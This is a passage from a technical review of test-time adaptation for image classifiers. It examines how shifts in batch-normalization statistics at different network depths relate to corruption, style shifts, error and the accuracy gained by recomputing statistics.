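|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | Shallow | 0.0716 | 0.0227 |
| Amazon to webcam | Deep | 0.0614 | 0.0134 |
| Amazon to DSLR | Shallow | 0.2307 | 0.0266 |
| Amazon to DSLR | Deep | 0.0502 | 0.0140 |

The shallow layer shifted more than the deep layer for both cameras. Its divergence was 17% higher for the webcam pictures and 4.6 times as high for the DSLR pictures. A single depth profile for "natural shifts" would be misleading, because even two cameras photographing the same kinds of office objects can produce different profiles. Two layers are also too few to show where in the network the change takes place.

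Recomputing the statistics reduced all four divergences by 68% to 88%, in the deep layer as well as the shallow one. This supports the part of claim 2 about the statistics themselves. However, accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the DSLR pictures and 3.9 for the webcam pictures, although the DSLR pictures had the larger shift in the shallow layer. This is an early sign that a larger shift need not come with a larger accuracy gain.

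### Painted styles and different objects

Pan and colleagues measured many more layers, calculating the symmetric KL divergence at 17 points along ResNet-50, after the first convolution and after each of the 16 residual blocks (groups of layers whose output is added to their input). They compared photographs with the Monet-style versions described earlier, and real street scenes from the Cityscapes collection with scenes from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*. To measure a change of content, they split the ImageNet validation set into two halves with 500 classes each.

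The Monet divergence fell with depth, while the class divergence lay mostly in the deep layers. This is the clearest evidence that appearance and content affect different depths. But in the chart comparing the two, Pan and colleagues enlarged the class bars tenfold to make them visible, so where a class bar is as tall as the Monet bar beside it, the actual class divergence is only a tenth as large. The chart therefore shows that content differences grow with depth, but not that they outweigh style differences in the deep layers.

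The painted versions came from CycleGAN, a program trained to translate between two collections of pictures. The Monet result conflicts with claim 3, but only for one uniform style. ImageNet-R mixes many styles and might still shift the later layers as well.

This profile also calls for caution because Pan and colleagues used different statistics from those in batch normalization. They averaged each channel over all its positions to get one number per image, then took the mean and variance of those numbers across images. This leaves out the variation within each image. Suppose a channel's image averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 and its individual activations have a standard deviation of 1. If the mean rises by 0.3 and nothing else changes, the symmetric KL divergence is 1 for the image averages and 0.09 for the individual activations.

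The size of this effect could depend on depth. Early channel maps in ResNet-50 have $56\times56$ positions and the last ones have $7\times7$, so averaging probably removes more of the variation in early layers and makes a given shift there look larger. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because the same calculation gave the opposite profile for the class split.

In *Reducing the feature divergence of RGB and near-infrared images using Switchable Normalization*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) compared the features of colour and near-infrared aerial pictures of farmland at 34 points in ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Here too, the divergence was lower in deeper layers. The network labelled each pixel, for example as a waterway or a patch of weeds, and was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions. When trained on colour pictures, it scored 46.05% on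 colour pictures and 18.29% on near-infrared ones.

ResNet-50's error on the ImageNet validation set was 24.3% for the original photographs and 54.5% for the Monet versions, even though the late layers' statistics had shifted less than the early layers'. A small late shift therefore doesn't mean that the network has corrected for the change in style. Either small changes in late statistics raise the error a lot, or much of the increase comes from changes that means and variances don't capture.

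### Removing the early shift during training

Pan and colleagues used their measurements to design IBN-Net, a family of networks that combine batch normalization with instance normalization, which subtracts each image's own channel mean and divides by its standard deviation. IBN-Net-a applies instance normalization to half the channels of one layer in each block, in the first three of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks. IBN-Net-b applies it to all channels at three points early in the network. Pan and colleagues trained both versions with these layers in place, so the experiment tests a different architecture, not test-time adaptation.

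| Validation images | ResNet-50 error | IBN-Net-a error | IBN-Net-b error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.27% | 22.54% | 23.64% |
| 50 added to all three colour channels | 28.22% | 25.54% | 23.82% |
| Contrast raised by half | 40.01% | 35.97% | 23.64% |
| Monet style | 54.51% | 51.57% | 50.45% |

The contrast change did not affect IBN-Net-b, as the theory of affine shifts predicts. Raising the contrast multiplies each image's deviations from its mean by the same factor, and normalizing each image separately cancels that factor.

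The result for Monet style was different. Instance normalization removed each image's mean and variance at three early points in IBN-Net-b, which sharply reduced the divergence between photographs and paintings. But the network still lost 26.8 percentage points of accuracy on the paintings, compared with 30.2 for ResNet-50. The shift in early statistics therefore seems to account for only a small part of the lost accuracy. This is consistent with a weaker version of claim 3, in which renditions also damage something else.

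Pan and colleagues also varied how many groups of blocks had instance normalization. On the original images, the error of IBN-Net-a fell from 24.27% with none to 22.54% with three groups, then rose to 22.96% with all four. They concluded that the statistics of deep layers contain content information that the network needs. The rise of 0.42 percentage points is modest evidence for this on its own.

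### Corruptions

The most direct test of claim 1 is in an appendix by Schneider and colleagues. They estimated the feature statistics of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the clean validation set and on 95 corrupted versions of it (19 corruptions at five severities each). Four of the 19 corruptions are ones the benchmark's designers set aside for tuning. For each normalization layer, they then calculated the raw and source-normalized Wasserstein distances and the Jeffrey divergence between the clean and corrupted statistics, and averaged each measure over the corruptions.

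All three distances were largest in the first and final layers. The downsampling layers stood out most. These layers, at the start of each of the four groups, resize a block's input to match its output so that the network can add the two. The raw distance had a noticeably different profile from the other two, as expected, because it depends on the size of the activations.

Claim 1 is therefore at best half right for ResNet-50, because corruptions shift feature statistics in late layers as well as early ones. Schneider and colleagues suggested that ImageNet-C contains both superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, which early layers can correct, and more "high-level" changes that only later layers can correct. If so, the hypothesis's premise that synthetic corruptions are purely low-level is wrong.

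The averages can't show whether each corruption shifts both ends of the network. They would still be high at both ends if brightness shifted mainly the first layers and some other corruption mainly the last. Corruptions can differ a great deal in this way. In transformer-based language models that also take images, *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that only noise and contrast produced a sizable shift common to all images early in the network.

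The number of channels may also exaggerate the late shift. Schneider and colleagues' formulas sum the channels' contributions without dividing by the number of channels, which in ResNet-50 rises from 64 in the first normalization layer to 2,048 in the widest late ones. If every channel shifted by the same amount relative to its spread, $\widetilde W^2$ would be 32 times as large in the widest layers as in the first, and $\widetilde W$ about 5.7 times as large. If their charts follow the formulas exactly, part of the late peak could come from width alone. Width can't explain the early peak, since the first layers are the narrowest, so an average per channel would probably support claim 1 more strongly.

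More recently, Jiang and colleagues found yet another profile in ResNet-50, with the middle layers shifting most and the shallow and deep ones less. They wanted to find which layers shift enough to justify normalizing different groups of images separately. For each layer, they averaged the per-channel KL divergence of the target from the source, then multiplied the average by a factor between 1.5 and 2 that is higher when the channels differ more from each other.

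The weighting is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Schneider and colleagues, because it can favour one layer over another by at most a third. But before measuring, Schneider and colleagues fully adapted the earlier layers to one corruption at a time, while Jiang and colleagues used the first few batches of a data stream and normalized them with a blend of source and target statistics. No study seems to have compared these procedures on the same images, so it is unclear which difference matters.

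Other recent measurements in convolutional networks are hard to find. Some of the newest work on drift across layers, including *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), is on transformers, and most transformers store no batch statistics to compare.

### Shifts inherited from earlier layers

A large distance in a late layer may come from a shift that began in an earlier one. If fog raises the mean of an early channel by 1, and a filter in a later layer gives that channel a weight of 0.5, the mean of the later channel rises by 0.5 even though the pattern that the later filter detects has not changed. Layers in between that use their stored statistics subtract the same constants as before, so they do not remove the shift.

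IBN-Net gives some evidence that this happens in practice. In IBN-Net-b, the photo-to-Monet divergence dropped after each instance normalization layer and stayed lower in deep layers that had no instance normalization. The simplest explanation is that part of the shift in the deep layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 comes from its early layers. But the two networks have different weights, so this comparison can't show how large that part is.

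The measurements differ in whether they allow for inheritance:

| Measurement | Shift | Quantity | Layers | Had earlier layers already been adapted? | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, before adaptation | Amazon to webcam or DSLR | Symmetric KL | One shallow and one deep, Inception-BN | No | Shallow |
| Li and colleagues, after adaptation | Same | Symmetric KL | Same | Yes | Shallow, but much smaller |
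| Pan and colleagues | Photographs to Monet style | Symmetric KL of image averages | 17 points, ResNet-50 | No | Early |
| Pan and colleagues | One set of 500 classes to another | Symmetric KL of image averages | 17 points, ResNet-50 | No | Late |
| Yang and colleagues | Colour to near-infrared | Symmetric KL | 34 points, ResNet-101 | No | Early |
| Schneider and colleagues | 95 corruption conditions | Wasserstein (raw and normalized), Jeffrey | Normalization layers, ResNet-50 | Yes | First and final |
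| Jiang and colleagues | Corrupted images | One-way KL, weighted | Normalization layers, ResNet-50 | Partly | Middle |

Schneider and colleagues divided the network into stages, each with only a few normalization layers. They ran all 50,000 images through the first stage, updated its statistics, and passed the adapted outputs to the second stage. A stage with three normalization layers needed three passes, because each layer's statistics are correct only after the previous layer's have been updated.

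The earlier layers were therefore already using target statistics when Schneider and colleagues measured a late layer. This suggests that the late-layer distances are not simply early changes in mean and variance passed along by the network, although Schneider and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The late peak is stronger evidence against claim 1 than a similar peak in an unadapted network would be.

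The late shift might come from a low-level corruption that the early layers couldn't fully correct, rather than from high-level features. Recomputing the statistics leaves some early damage in place, such as missing edges or leftover noise, and later layers can turn that damage into new changes in mean and variance.

For their Monet result, Pan and colleagues adapted none of the layers, so later layers could inherit the early shift. The divergence still fell with depth, so the network itself seems to have reduced the difference. If painting had changed the statistics mainly in the late layers, the divergence should have risen with depth.

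### What channel-by-channel distances miss

The correlation between two channels can change while their means and variances stay the same. Suppose two normalized channels each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and vary independently on clean images. Noise then gives them a correlation of 0.5, but their means and variances after normalization are unchanged, so all four distances at that layer are zero. If a later filter adds the two channels, the variance of their sum still rises from 2 to 3.

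This is one way a late shift can appear even after every earlier layer has been adapted. Recomputing the later layer's statistics would rescale the sum, but the two channels would still fluctuate together.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that diagonal covariances are a simplification and expect full ones to improve their estimates of the shift. But full covariances are harder to estimate, because a layer with 2,048 channels has about 2.1 million pairs of channels. Li and colleagues give a similar reason for adapting each channel separately. Removing correlations between channels requires inverting the covariance matrix, but a batch usually has fewer images than a layer has channels, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

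This omission could be serious for artistic renditions. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a review of methods for training image-labelling networks to cope with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, cites several studies that found style information in the covariance between channels. This fits the early style-transfer method that compared pairs of channels. The Monet profile may therefore understate the shift for the paintings, and it doesn't show whether the missing part was in the early or late layers.

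*Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) raises a similar objection to recomputation itself, arguing that normalization alone can't fix these shifts because they alter more than means and variances. Per-channel distances are still a suitable measure of how much recomputation will change, since it adjusts only each channel's mean and variance, but they are less suitable for judging whether a shift is low-level or high-level.

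### Sketches, cartoons and class information

An arXiv search found no layer-by-layer distances for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. The search did not include a separate query for DomainNet, a large collection that includes photographs, paintings and sketches. Claim 3 therefore lacks a direct measurement on the test sets it is meant to explain.

The closest substitute comes from work on training networks to handle unfamiliar styles. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) used PACS, a collection of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They recorded each image's channel means and standard deviations after each of a ResNet's four groups of blocks and plotted them in two dimensions. Images clustered by type, such as sketch or photograph, after the first three groups of blocks and mainly by class after the fourth.

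This suggests that sketches and cartoons differ from photographs in early and middle layers, contrary to a simple reading of claim 3. But the network was trained on several of these types of image, whereas an ImageNet classifier is trained mostly on photographs. Training on sketches may have made the last group of layers less sensitive to the difference between a drawn dog and a photographed one. A classifier without that training could also show a large shift in its late layers. The plots show which images are similar but not how far apart the clusters are, so they can't replace a distance measurement.

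Zhou and colleagues attribute the change in the fourth group to the network's structure. After this group, which is the last, the network averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to the layer that predicts the class. These channel means are therefore the classifier's input for each image, and training forces them to differ between classes.

Results with their training method, MixStyle, support this explanation. MixStyle blends the channel means and standard deviations of two images during training to simulate new styles. Average accuracy on a type of image left out of training was 79.5% without the method and 82.8% with blending after the first three groups. Also blending after the fourth group lowered it to 75.6%. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C for a method that creates restyled variants of an image's features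 to judge how reliable a prediction is. It made little difference which of the first three blocks the style statistics came from, but taking them from the fourth led to much larger errors in the estimated confidence.

Vianna and colleagues looked for class information in individual channels. In each layer of a 26-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they used the Wasserstein distance to find the 10% of channels that shifted most when a batch contained only one class and the 10% that shifted most when it contained all ten. The two sets overlapped more in early layers than in late ones. When they compared two single-class batches, such as planes and cats, the sets could differ substantially throughout the network. Late layers are thus more sensitive to content overall, but content also affects early layers.

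ImageNet-R covers only some of ImageNet's classes. These findings, together with the class split by Pan and colleagues, suggest that the change of classes alone would shift its statistics in late layers. Researchers who compare ImageNet-R with the full source statistics in future could mistake the effect of the missing classes for a high-level difference between renditions and photographs.

A fairer comparison would take the source statistics from validation photographs of the same 200 classes, in the same proportions. ImageNet-Sketch doesn't need this correction. For both sets, researchers could adapt the network stage by stage, average the normalized distance over channels, and compare it with the distance for a corruption that causes the same error before adaptation. If claim 3 is right about where renditions shift the statistics, the distances for renditions should be smaller than those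 for the corruption in the early layers and larger in the late layers.

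## Correlations between statistic distance, error and adaptation gain

Claim 4 is that layer-wise statistic distances predict adaptation gains. Most published correlations, however, are between distance and error. A distance that predicts how badly a classifier does on corrupted images may not predict how much recomputing the statistics will help.

### Error before, error after and gain

Take four invented corruptions:

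| Distance | Error before adaptation | Error after adaptation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 12 |

Distance has a correlation of 1 with the error before adaptation, 0.98 with the error after it, and 0 with the gain.

Real corruptions could easily produce something similar, because a more severe corruption both moves the feature statistics further and destroys more of the picture.

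If both errors follow straight lines in the distance $D$, the gain does too:

$$E_{\text{before}}=a_0+b_0D,\qquad E_{\text{after}}=a_1+b_1D,\qquad G=(a_0-a_1)+(b_0-b_1)D.$$

The gain rises with distance only if error increases faster with distance before adaptation than after it ($b_0>b_1$). If both slopes are steep but equal, the gain does not change with distance.

### Distance and error on ImageNet-C

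Schneider and colleagues averaged the source-normalized Wasserstein distance over all of ResNet-50's layers for each corruption at each severity. This average correlated with the error both before and after full adaptation. The relationship was nearly linear within each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital).

They then used the distance to estimate error without labels. In each category, they fitted a line to the five severities of the one corruption that the benchmark sets aside for tuning, and applied it to the category's other corruptions. In the main summary, they report that the estimates were off by about 1–2 points within a single corruption and 5–15 points across a category. Their appendix gives a wider range within a corruption, from 0.6 points for saturation to 5.5 for spatter in the unadapted model. They tested the within-corruption estimates on the same five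 points they used to fit the line, so these are not real predictions.

The lines underestimated the average error across a category in all four cases, before and after adaptation. For weather corruptions, the unadapted model's estimated error was 42.9% and its actual error was 53.9%. Corruptions at the same distance can therefore have quite different errors, even when they are of the same general kind.

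The correlation with error after adaptation is harder to interpret. The distance compares the original source and target statistics, and recomputation removes that gap. Once the network has recomputed its statistics on all 50,000 images, every channel's normalized mean and variance are back at their source values. Schneider and colleagues take the correlation to mean that the distance predicts the mismatch that remains, but the remaining error must have another cause, such as lost detail. The distance probably tracks this error because severe corruptions both shift the statistics and cause this other damage.

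Averaging over layers also removes the information needed to support claim 4. A corruption with a distance of 3 in an early layer and 1 in a late layer has the same average as one with those distances swapped. The average also gives more weight to the wide late layers.

One experiment isolates the effect of the statistics by running clean photographs through networks that held the statistics of corrupted ones. The error was about 24% with the correct statistics, and rose to 93.6% with noise statistics, 57.1% with blur statistics, 46.2% with digital ones and 43.7% with weather ones. Because the photographs were clean, the wrong statistics caused all of the extra error. The error correlated with statistic distance.

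This is good evidence that a large mismatch does harm by itself, but it doesn't show that correcting the mismatch brings an equally large gain. Noise statistics made the network about 70 points worse on clean pictures, but the right statistics made it only about 15 points better on noisy ones, probably because the noise had already hidden much of the information the network uses.

### Gains by corruption

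The same appendix allows a rough test of claim 4. It gives the average errors and each line's slope and intercept, which together imply each group's average distance, though it doesn't list the distances themselves. The lines for error before and after adaptation imply the same distances. In the table, the first four rows are averages over the benchmark's 15 main corruptions, and the other four are the single corruptions used to fit the lines.

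| Corruptions | Average distance | Error before | Error after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.76 | 73.3% | 58.4% | 14.9 |
| Blur | 1.47 | 64.9% | 55.7% | 9.2 |
| Weather | 1.42 | 53.9% | 43.8% | 10.0 |
| Digital | 1.22 | 54.4% | 41.5% | 12.8 |
| Speckle noise | 2.55 | 64.5% | 51.2% | 13.3 |
| Spatter | 1.73 | 50.8% | 41.6% | 9.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.57 | 58.1% | 57.4% | 0.8 |
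| Saturation | 0.85 | 38.1% | 31.1% | 7.0 |

Across these rows, distance has a correlation of 0.82 with error before adaptation, 0.67 with error after it and 0.52 with the gain. Leaving out Gaussian blur raises the correlation with gain to 0.79. The correlation with gain depends so heavily on one row that it is weak evidence either way, but distance does seem to predict gain less well than it predicts error before adaptation.

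Gaussian blur and spatter have similar distances, yet recomputation recovered less than 1 point on Gaussian blur and more than 9 on spatter. Mehrbod and colleagues also found almost no gain on Gaussian blur, so the small gain is unlikely to be due to chance in one experiment. Digital corruptions have the smallest distance of the four categories but the second-largest gain.

Each slope measures how the gain changes as a single corruption becomes more severe. The fitted gain rises by 13.8 points per unit of distance for saturation, 8.0 for spatter and 6.5 for speckle noise, but falls by 5.2 for Gaussian blur. Each line is fitted to only five points, so the exact values are uncertain. The negative slope for blur is consistent with the earlier point that heavy blur erases detail that recomputation can't restore.

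All of these distances are averages over layers. Schneider and colleagues also charted, for each corruption, the distance at each layer and the error before and after adaptation. They report that distances generally grow with severity and that adaptation lowers the error on every corruption. They did not fit the gains to the distances at particular layers, and they give both sets of results only as charts, so it is unclear whether early-layer distances would predict the gains better than the average does.

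### Room for improvement

A simpler explanation for large gains is that badly damaged images leave more accuracy to recover. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) give this explanation for their results on CIFAR-10-C. They recomputed the statistics of a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) on batches of 200 images. The average gain rose steadily with severity, from 3.5 points at the lowest level to 23.1 at the highest. On severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

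Recomputation lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions. All seven were mild versions of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, on which the unadapted network was already at least about 90% accurate.

Brightness and contrast are among the clearest examples of low-level changes, so a simple version of the hypothesis has difficulty explaining these failures. They don't contradict claim 4, though, because a mild change should also produce a small distance. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not measure distances, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

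A high error before adaptation is not enough for a large gain. On ImageNet-C, the error before adaptation was 58% for Gaussian blur and 38% for saturation, but the gain was about nine times as large for saturation. The type of corruption doesn't determine how much recomputation will help either, because the order of the categories depends on the dataset and network. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain was 14.4 points for blur and 7.3 for digital corruptions, whereas on ImageNet-C it was larger for digital corruptions.

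### Distance in a late layer

Nado and colleagues measured distance at one layer, just before the output of a 20-layer ResNet. For each of the 95 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, they fitted normal distributions to the training and test activations and estimated the KL divergence between them. They compared this divergence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A lower score is better, and a confident wrong answer raises it more than a less confident one.

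The Brier score worsened as the divergence grew, and accuracy fell roughly linearly. With recomputed statistics, the divergences clustered near zero and the scores were consistently lower.

This fits the idea that shifted statistics cause errors, but it is not evidence that early layers play a special role. Statistics from a layer near the output were enough to produce the correlation on the usual synthetic corruptions. Because late layers can inherit shifts from earlier ones, a correlation at a single depth is weak evidence of where the problem began.

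### The distance that remains

Recomputation does not correct the relationships between channels. Nado and colleagues examined these using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which give the amount of variation along each direction in which the channels vary together. On corrupted images, recomputation brought the eigenvalues closer to those from training but did not match them. They suggest that the remaining difference may explain why the adapted network was still less confident than on clean images. Two covariance matrices can have the same eigenvalues but different directions of variation, so this comparison could miss part of the mismatch.

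In *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai (2022) found that a larger gap remained after adaptation when a target set mixed several corruptions than when it contained only one. They measured the gap with the Fréchet distance on the last layer's features, averaged over positions. For normal distributions, this is the squared Wasserstein distance with the covariances between channels included.

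Their own method, CAFe, matches covariances as well as means and variances. It stores these statistics for the source data in advance, then adjusts the network's weights on target images to bring the target statistics closer to the stored ones. To avoid estimating a full covariance matrix from a batch of 256 images, CAFe divides the 2,048 features into 128 groups of strongly correlated features and computes covariances only within each group. A second training objective, infomax, rewards predictions that are individually confident but varied across the batch.

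CAFe left the smallest Fréchet distance of the methods compared. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was also the highest:

| Method | Each corruption and severity separate | Severities mixed | Corruptions and severities mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.1% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 50.3% | 48.0% | 39.9% |
| Infomax only | 60.2% | 57.5% | 46.5% |
| CAFe without infomax | 57.4% | 54.4% | 43.8% |
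| CAFe without covariances | 60.3% | 58.6% | 47.2% |
| CAFe | 60.8% | 59.0% | 48.6% |

The top two rows are useful for claim 4. Mixing everything left the unadapted accuracy unchanged but reduced recomputation's gain from 11.1 points to 0.7, so the error before adaptation can't determine the gain. Mixing only the severities of one corruption still left a gain of 8.6 points, perhaps because the images shift in similar directions by different amounts. A useful predictor of gain would have to reflect both how consistent the images in a set are and how far their pooled statistics have moved.

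The rest of the table shows that closing the distance is not enough to restore accuracy. CAFe still did 12.2 points worse on the fully mixed set than on separate corruptions, a wider gap than the 10.4 points for recomputed statistics. Matching covariances added only 0.5 points on separate corruptions and 1.4 on the fully mixed set. Infomax alone, which isn't designed to match the source features, did better than the matching objective alone.

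### Similar distances with different gains

The Office photographs are one of the few datasets with published accuracy gains and feature distances at two depths. When Li and colleagues adapted a network from Amazon product pictures to pictures from two cameras, the shallow-layer divergence fell about four times as far for the DSLR pictures as for the webcam ones, but accuracy rose less for the DSLR pictures (2.6 points against 3.9). The deep-layer divergence fell further for the webcam pictures (0.048 against 0.036). If early-layer statistics explained the gains, accuracy should have risen more for the DSLR pictures, but two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

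The reverse transfers raise another difficulty. Recomputation lowered accuracy by 0.3 points when a network trained on DSLR pictures was tested on Amazon ones, and by 0.5 points for webcam to Amazon. Symmetric KL divergence is the same in both directions, and the early part of the network stayed frozen during training on each source, so the shallow-layer distance between two collections should be about the same either way. Yet the gain was positive in one direction and negative in the other.

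Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that the same shift in the mean can call for opposite decisions. Take the earlier example of two equally common classes centred on −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1, and a boundary at 0. In their model, adaptation moves the boundary to the mean of the target data, which can rise from 0 to 1 in two ways:

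- Every activation rises by 1. Moving the boundary to 1 cuts the error from 8.0% to 2.3%.
- The activations stay where they are, but the positive class now makes up 75% of the data. Moving the boundary to 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%.

Including the variance in the distance hardly helps. The squared Wasserstein distance from the source is 1.00 when the activations rise and 1.06 when the class proportions change, but adaptation gains 5.7 points in the first case and loses 9.7 in the second. Any test of claim 4 therefore has to hold class proportions fixed.

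Jhawar and Wang also show that very small shifts are not worth correcting, because a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the mean. For $n$ images, classes centred on $\pm\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each class, adaptation helps only if the shift exceeds about

$$\delta_c=\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With the values above and 200 images, the threshold is about 0.16. This may be why recomputation was slightly harmful on mild brightness and fog. A real channel's mean is less noisy than in the model because it also averages over positions, so the formula is a guide to the pattern but not the exact threshold.

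### Predicting gains without labels

Several recent methods try to predict without labels whether adaptation will help, mostly from a network's predictions or its final features. *MORPHEUS* (Danilowski, Murphy et al.) chooses an adaptation method based on the uncertainty of the predictions and the geometry of the final features, including how tightly they cluster around class averages.

Jhawar and Wang tested this approach on 675 conditions built from CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. The options were to leave the network alone, recompute its statistics or use one of three other methods, including Tent. Never adapting gave an average accuracy 4.98 points below that of the best choice for each condition. Choosing by prediction uncertainty reduced this gap only to 4.14 points, while adding the feature geometry reduced it to 1.17. A selector that also recorded how the network's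 outputs changed over the stream of images reduced it to 0.31.

Changing only the order of images in the stream changed which method was best in 157 of 270 matched pairs. On DomainNet-126, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches, this happened in 33 of 36 pairs. A distance calculated over the whole target set is the same for any order, so it could not have predicted these changes. Under randomized conditions, recording order no longer gave an advantage, and a version of MORPHEUS did slightly better, with a loss of 0.21 points against 0.34.

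Other work does not use feature distances. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) estimates accuracy from confidence scores. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a few target labels, partly because average accuracy hides the batches where adaptation does harm. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) estimates how much a proposed correction would improve on the source model and sets the correction's strength accordingly.

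An arXiv search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that predicts adaptation gains from early-layer and late-layer distances. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) has the closest layer-wise measurement. It compares source and test statistics on two collections of cell images, which are too few to relate distance to gain.

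### The missing regression

A direct test of claim 4 would fit the gain on each target set $i$ to its early-layer and late-layer distances:

$$G_i=\beta_0+\beta_1D_i^{\text{early}}+\beta_2D_i^{\text{late}}+\beta_3E_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $E_i$ is the error before adaptation, included to account for room for improvement, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The target sets would include each ImageNet-C corruption at each severity, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. As in the comparison proposed earlier, the source photographs and every target set would cover the same 200 ImageNet-R classes, here in equal numbers, and distances would be averages per channel. The batch size would be the same for every set.

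The five severities of one corruption are not independent, so the 95 corruption conditions provide less evidence than 95 independent ones would. Renditions, sketches and new photographs would add only three points. Splitting ImageNet-R into cartoons, tattoos, origami and so on would add more, and would show whether recomputation works better on a single style. Researchers would need to measure $E_i$ on different images from those used for the gain, because otherwise the same chance errors would enter both sides of the equation and create a correlation.

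If the low-level form of claim 4 is right, $\beta_1$ should be clearly positive even with the other terms included. Renditions should also have small early-layer distances and lie close to the line fitted to corruptions alone. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) provides some evidence about late features. Using the final features of a pretrained image model, it found larger shifts in mean and covariance for DomainNet than for any other benchmark it compared, including brightness changes in CIFAR-10-C. It did not measure early layers or adaptation gains.

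Renditions might instead have large early-layer distances and small gains. Early-layer distance would then fail as a predictor for the comparison that the hypothesis is meant to explain. The mixed-corruption results suggest next measuring how widely the statistics of individual images spread around the pooled values.

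## Interventions on selected layers

A correlation between statistic distance and error may only mean that severe corruptions increase both. Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening on the network: they adapt only some layers at a time and compare accuracy on the same images. If adapting early layers recovers much more accuracy than adapting late ones, severity can't explain the difference, because both versions of the network were tested on the same images.

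The result still shows only where a repair works, and the shift may have begun in another layer. In the earlier fog example, an offset of 1 in an early channel raised the mean of a later channel by 0.5. Recomputing only the later layer's mean would remove that 0.5, even though the change began in the early layer. But a later layer can't repair all early damage. Suppose an early channel's normalized activations are −1, 0.5 and 2 for three images, and a corruption lowers each by 3. ReLU then turns all three into 0, and recomputing a later layer's mean or variance can't restore the differences between them.

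### Damage in a known place

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how closely the best part of a network to retrain matches the part that was damaged. They added random noise to the weights of one part of a 26-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They then retrained one part on labelled clean images and kept the rest frozen. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

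| Retrained part | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Output layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part generally worked best. But when the noise was in the output layer, retraining block 3 restored just as much accuracy, so a successful repair late in the network doesn't show exactly where the damage was. A successful repair in block 1 is more informative, because retraining that block restored little accuracy when the noise was anywhere else. The analogy with corruptions is loose, though, since a corruption changes the network's input and leaves its weights intact.

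### Recomputing statistics in part of the network

Burns and Steinhardt recomputed statistics in only some of the 37 normalization layers of a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10-C, they skipped recomputation in the first or last 1, 4 or 16 layers and varied how many of the ten classes the target images covered. When the images covered only one class, skipping the last 16 layers prevented the collapse in accuracy described earlier, while skipping early layers did not. The contrast was weaker on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet.

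This is good evidence that late layers cause most of the harm from changed class proportions, which shift a channel's mean even when the pictures look normal. It is weaker evidence about corruptions, because skipping the late layers helps here by preventing a new error, which it could do no matter which layers the corruption itself affects.

Target data with all ten classes would allow a fairer test, but Burns and Steinhardt report those results only as curves. Vianna and colleagues ran a similar test with a 26-layer ResNet, recomputing the statistics only up to a chosen layer. On noisy images with balanced classes, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 of about 30 already gave much higher accuracy than no adaptation. On clean images with missing classes, accuracy fell slowly as they added early layers and faster as they added late ones.

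The first half of a network can therefore provide a substantial part of the benefit on small corrupted images. However, the 21 layers that Burns and Steinhardt kept make up more than half of their network, so "early" describes them only loosely.

In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured layers one at a time in networks for microcontrollers, where engineers merge batch normalization into the preceding filters to save computation. The merged layer no longer stores a mean and variance, but each channel's output on source data should still have a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $|\gamma|$. The method keeps a running estimate of the target mean and standard deviation and rescales each channel to match the source values, which has the same effect as recomputing the statistics.

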